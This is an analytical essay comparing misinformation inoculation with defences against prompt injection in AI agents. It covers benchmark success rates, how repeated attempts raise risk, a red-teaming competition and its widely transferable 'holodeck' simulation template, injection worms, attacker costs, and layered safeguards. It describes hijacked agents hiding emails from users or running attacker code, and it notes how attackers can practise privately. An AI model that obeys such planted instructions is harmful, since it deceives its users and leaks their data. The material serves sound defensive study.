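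A comparable test for prompt injection could use two cases with the same email, in which a colleague asks the assistant to forward the seating plan. In one case the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox, and in the other the user has told the assistant to do whatever the email asks. The wording and position of the instruction are identical, so the assistant can succeed in both cases only by considering what the user has authorised.

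Suppose two assistants each take 100 tests of each kind. The first wrongly forwards the plan 5 times and wrongly ignores the colleague 10 times, which gives a d′ of 2.9. The second makes these mistakes 2 and 22 times, which gives a d′ of 2.8. By attack success rate alone, the second assistant looks better, although it is no better at telling the two situations apart. A bank might still prefer it for its caution, because a leaked file can do far more harm than an ignored request.

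Current defences mostly aim at something easier. Chen and colleagues distinguish three goals. The first, which SecPO trains for, is to complete the user's task as if the planted instruction were absent. The second is to treat an instruction as ordinary text when the task calls for it. For instance, an assistant translating the colleague's email should translate the line about the seating plan, not leave it out or obey it. The third is to follow an instruction in outside text only when it fits what the user has asked for. They describe doing this reliably as an open problem, and warn that an instruction can look relevant to the user's task even when the user hasn't authorised it.

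## What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A low failure rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. An assistant may wrongly forward the seating plan in only 2 tests out of 100, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. Inoculation research offers little guidance on this problem because it defines success differently.

### Averages and determined attackers

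In a typical inoculation experiment, researchers show each participant one attack, which they chose in advance. They count the treatment as a success if treated people change their minds less on average than untreated people, even if a few treated people change their minds completely. This standard is sensible for a public information campaign. If a misleading video persuades 40 per cent of untreated viewers and 30 per cent of treated ones, treating a million viewers keeps 100,000 of them from forming a false belief.

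Security engineers ask whether a determined attacker ever succeeds, since one leaked file may be all the attacker wants. The treatment looks much worse by this standard. If every viewer saw ten such videos, each with the same independent chance of persuading them, 99.4 per cent of untreated viewers and 97.2 per cent of treated viewers would believe at least one.

### The formula and the published figures

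If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.2 per cent, that chance is 3 per cent after 15 attempts, 18 per cent after 100 and 86 per cent after 1,000.

Published results can be used to check whether attempts are independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. The card also covers tests of coding and computer use, with 200 attempts per scenario, and of web browsing, with 10. The Decoder's *Claude Opus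 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test of that model, which went up to 100 attempts.

| Model and test | Single attempts that succeed | Attempts per case | Cases lost, if attempts were independent | Cases lost, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
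| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

The attackers always won fewer cases than the formula predicts. Rounding can't explain even the smallest gap. The lowest rate that rounds to 0.2 per cent is 0.15 per cent, and at that rate the formula still predicts that they would win 2.2 per cent of cases.

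The computer-use test shows the reason most clearly. Attacks succeeded in 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts, but that average doesn't match the rate in any of the 14 scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where attacks worked about 7.5 per cent of the time, so an attacker with 200 attempts was almost certain to succeed at least once. In the other 13 scenarios, all 2,600 attempts failed.

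Attempts on the same case are therefore correlated. A failed attempt suggests that the case is hard or that this kind of trick doesn't work on the model, and either would make the next attempt more likely to fail too. Whenever cases differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates how many cases an attacker will eventually win.

This is good for most users but bad for those whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario. It also means that a developer can't calculate the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, the formula was wrong by about 5 percentage points at 10 attempts and by 36 at 100.

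### Rates for deployed models

The IPI benchmark compares many commercial models. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
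| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the set-up doesn't obviously favour its own models. It tested them without their usual extra safeguards, and the others through public services that may have had some. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark is a static test for Opus 5, because Gray Swan collected the attacks early in 2026 and nobody had revised them against that model.

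Newer models do better still. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent for an older model, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the older model and about 330 against Astra. However, the test attacks come from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, and a model should do best against the kind of attack it trained on.

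The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the attack success rate on OpenAI's own test was 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. Luna was the most robust of the three on that test, but by far the least robust on the IPI benchmark.

### A public competition

Human attackers who see how a model responds are a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an AI agent had a harmless task and the participant had one place to plant text. In one, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing email. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent mark a message about an important contract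 deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. This requirement makes the test more realistic, since users rarely read the log of an agent's actions. It also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the rules on what the user saw.

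The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

Under the rules, attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. But the attackers couldn't continue an attack over several turns.

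Successes against Opus 4.5 were again concentrated in certain scenarios. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, participants would have broken about 80 per cent of the scenarios. They actually broke 13 of 37, or about 35 per cent, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

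The competition also shows how the formula could give too low an estimate. When attackers learn, later attempts succeed more often than the early ones on which the estimate is based. Attacks on several models, including SecAlign 70B, which Meta released with the Meta-SecAlign training, began to succeed more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found a strategy that worked and were reusing it.

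### Attacks that carry over

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Forty-four is a small number, and participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. But the asymmetry is large and holds across the whole set of models. Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on weak models rely on simple tricks, while an attack that gets past strong training exploits something more basic in how models follow instructions.

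One template worked especially widely. It told the agent that it was inside a simulation, like the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, and supplied a fake control panel. With small changes to its wording, it succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful versions came from a single participant.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses should therefore practise on the most robust one available. Less popular models are also at risk, because an attack written for another model may work on them.

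### One model, many copies

People react differently to the same misleading message, depending on what they know, how they feel about the subject and whether they are paying attention. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, and sometimes so do products with different names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

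The same average failure rate can therefore involve very different risks. Suppose each phishing email fools 1 per cent of people, and injections fool a model 1 per cent of the time on average. A criminal who sends one phishing email to a million people can expect about 10,000 victims. In an extreme case, 99 out of 100 injections never fool the model and one always does. The criminal can find that one by testing all 100 on a private copy of the assistant, then send it to a million users.

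Real attacks are less reliable than this. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had first beaten, many failed, partly because model outputs are partly random, though at least half succeeded against the Claude and GPT models. The reruns also used the original conversations, whereas every user's inbox is different. So a working injection won't succeed against every copy of a model, but it can succeed against a far larger share of them than the model's average failure rate suggests.

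An attacker may not need to choose the victims. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in which an attacker hid instructions in the title of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

Shared weights help the defender too. A developer who has trained an improved model protects every user at once by replacing the old one, whereas psychologists have to inoculate people one at a time.

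### Herd immunity

Psychologists who study inoculation sometimes hope for herd immunity against misinformation. In medicine, vaccinating enough people also protects the unvaccinated, because the disease no longer reaches enough new hosts to keep spreading. The same reasoning applies to misinformation only if inoculated people pass on fewer false claims.

Suppose each person who believes a false claim convinces R others. If a share v of the population is inoculated, and inoculation cuts the chance of being convinced by a fraction e, each believer convinces

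R · (1 − v·e)

others, and the claim dies out if this is below 1. If R is 1.2 and e is 0.2, campaigners would have to inoculate more than 83 per cent of the population. If R is 1.5, even inoculating everyone would not be enough, because each believer would still convince 1.2 others. The claim would spread more slowly, which may be worthwhile, but that isn't herd immunity.

The most direct support for herd immunity comes from computer simulations. In 2022, Toby Pilditch and colleagues simulated a social network whose members updated their beliefs as they heard from each other. Inoculation could limit the spread of misinformation, but only if it reached enough members early, before like-minded groups had settled on their beliefs. The simulation shows that herd immunity is possible under its assumptions, but not that real inoculation is strong enough to produce it. Most experiments on people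 measure ratings of headlines or beliefs rather than what people pass on. If protection halves within weeks, it would also be hard to keep enough of the population resistant at once.

Ordinary prompt injection has no equivalent, because the attacker sends the injection to each assistant directly. An assistant that ignores it does not protect a less secure assistant that reads the same web page.

The arithmetic of epidemics does apply to an injection that makes an assistant send copies of it to others. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on such worms, which spread across networks of AI agents. If each hijacked assistant emailed the injection to 20 others, and it worked on each with a probability of 0.2 per cent, each hijacked assistant would hijack 0.04 others on average, and the worm would quickly die out. But the worm's author would pick an injection already known to work. If that injection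 worked on half the assistants that read it, each hijacked assistant would hijack 10 others on average.

Stopping this worm would require more than 90 per cent of the assistants to run a model it couldn't fool. Using different models would help less than one might hope, because the attacks that succeeded against the most robust model also worked on the others about half the time or more.

### The cost of an attack

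A defence that sometimes fails can still be valuable if it makes attacks too expensive. In the SecPO experiments described earlier, a successful attack cost an average of $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 against SecPO. These averages understate the difference because they exclude failed attacks. The attacker won 63 of the 80 tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against SecPO. A failed search uses all 800 of its attempts, so it should cost at least as much as the average successful one. If so, attacking all 80 tasks costs at least $7.50 per success against Meta-SecAlign and about $400 per success against SecPO. The true difference is probably more than fiftyfold, compared with sixfold between the two averages, though this too is a rough figure.

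A cost of $400 might deter someone who wants to hijack a single inbox for a small gain, but it would matter much less to someone who could reuse the injection. If the same injection worked on 10,000 users, the search would cost 4 cents per victim. How much a higher cost deters attackers therefore depends on whether they have to start again for each target, which the SecPO experiments didn't test.

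Automation also makes attempts cheaper. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. OpenAI has since tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, and the human participants did so in 13 per cent. Criminals don't have GPT-Red, but the result suggests that skilled human labour won't remain the main expense of an attack.

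Attackers also risk getting caught, and this is where a low rate per attempt helps most. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender notices with probability q and shuts the attacker out for good. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / ( p + (1 − p)·q )

When q is 5 per cent, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 39 per cent against a model that fails on 3.1 per cent of single attempts, and 3.9 per cent against one that fails on 0.2 per cent. Without detection, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed against both. The calculation assumes independent attempts, but it shows why a low failure rate and good monitoring protect better together than either does alone.

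Anthropic makes a similar point about detection, and adds that its tests favour attackers, who can practise on the test scenarios. However, an attacker can avoid much of the risk of detection by practising on a private account and contacting the victim only once an injection works. The company that runs the model might notice such an account, but nobody would see the attacker practising on a downloaded open model. This is another reason that attacks that carry over between models matter.

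### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The published attack success rates can't prove that general prevention is impossible, since someone may still find a better design. They do show that companies should plan for some attacks to succeed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that even a 1 per cent success rate is a meaningful risk.

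One response is to put separate safeguards around the model. Anthropic's "auto mode" scans incoming material for injections before the model acts on it, and a second program blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. In the browsing test, 3.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder based its suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers on this result. But the result is for the model and its safeguards together, and it is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent in similar scenarios.

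Extra layers help most when they fail in different cases. Scanning incoming material cut the coding scenarios that attackers won against Opus 5 from 13 to 4. In the computer-use test, it roughly halved the share of successful attempts, but attackers still won one of the 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts, halving the success rate in a vulnerable scenario makes little difference to whether an attacker eventually succeeds.

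Because filters usually miss injections that resemble social engineering, OpenAI also limits what the agent can do. It analyses each risk as a combination of a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. If an agent reads strangers' email and can send data to any web address, the email is a source and the ability to send data is a sink. Removing either one stops the attack, and the sink is often easier to control because an ordinary program can check an outgoing address without judging whether an email is deceptive.

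Repeated attempts don't weaken a fixed limit of this kind. A cap on a customer's total refunds, unlike a cap on each request, limits what an attacker can get no matter how many persuasive messages they send. But limits also make an agent less useful, so ChatGPT sometimes asks the user to approve a transfer instead of blocking it. The attack then succeeds only if the user agrees, but the attacker can try to persuade the user too.
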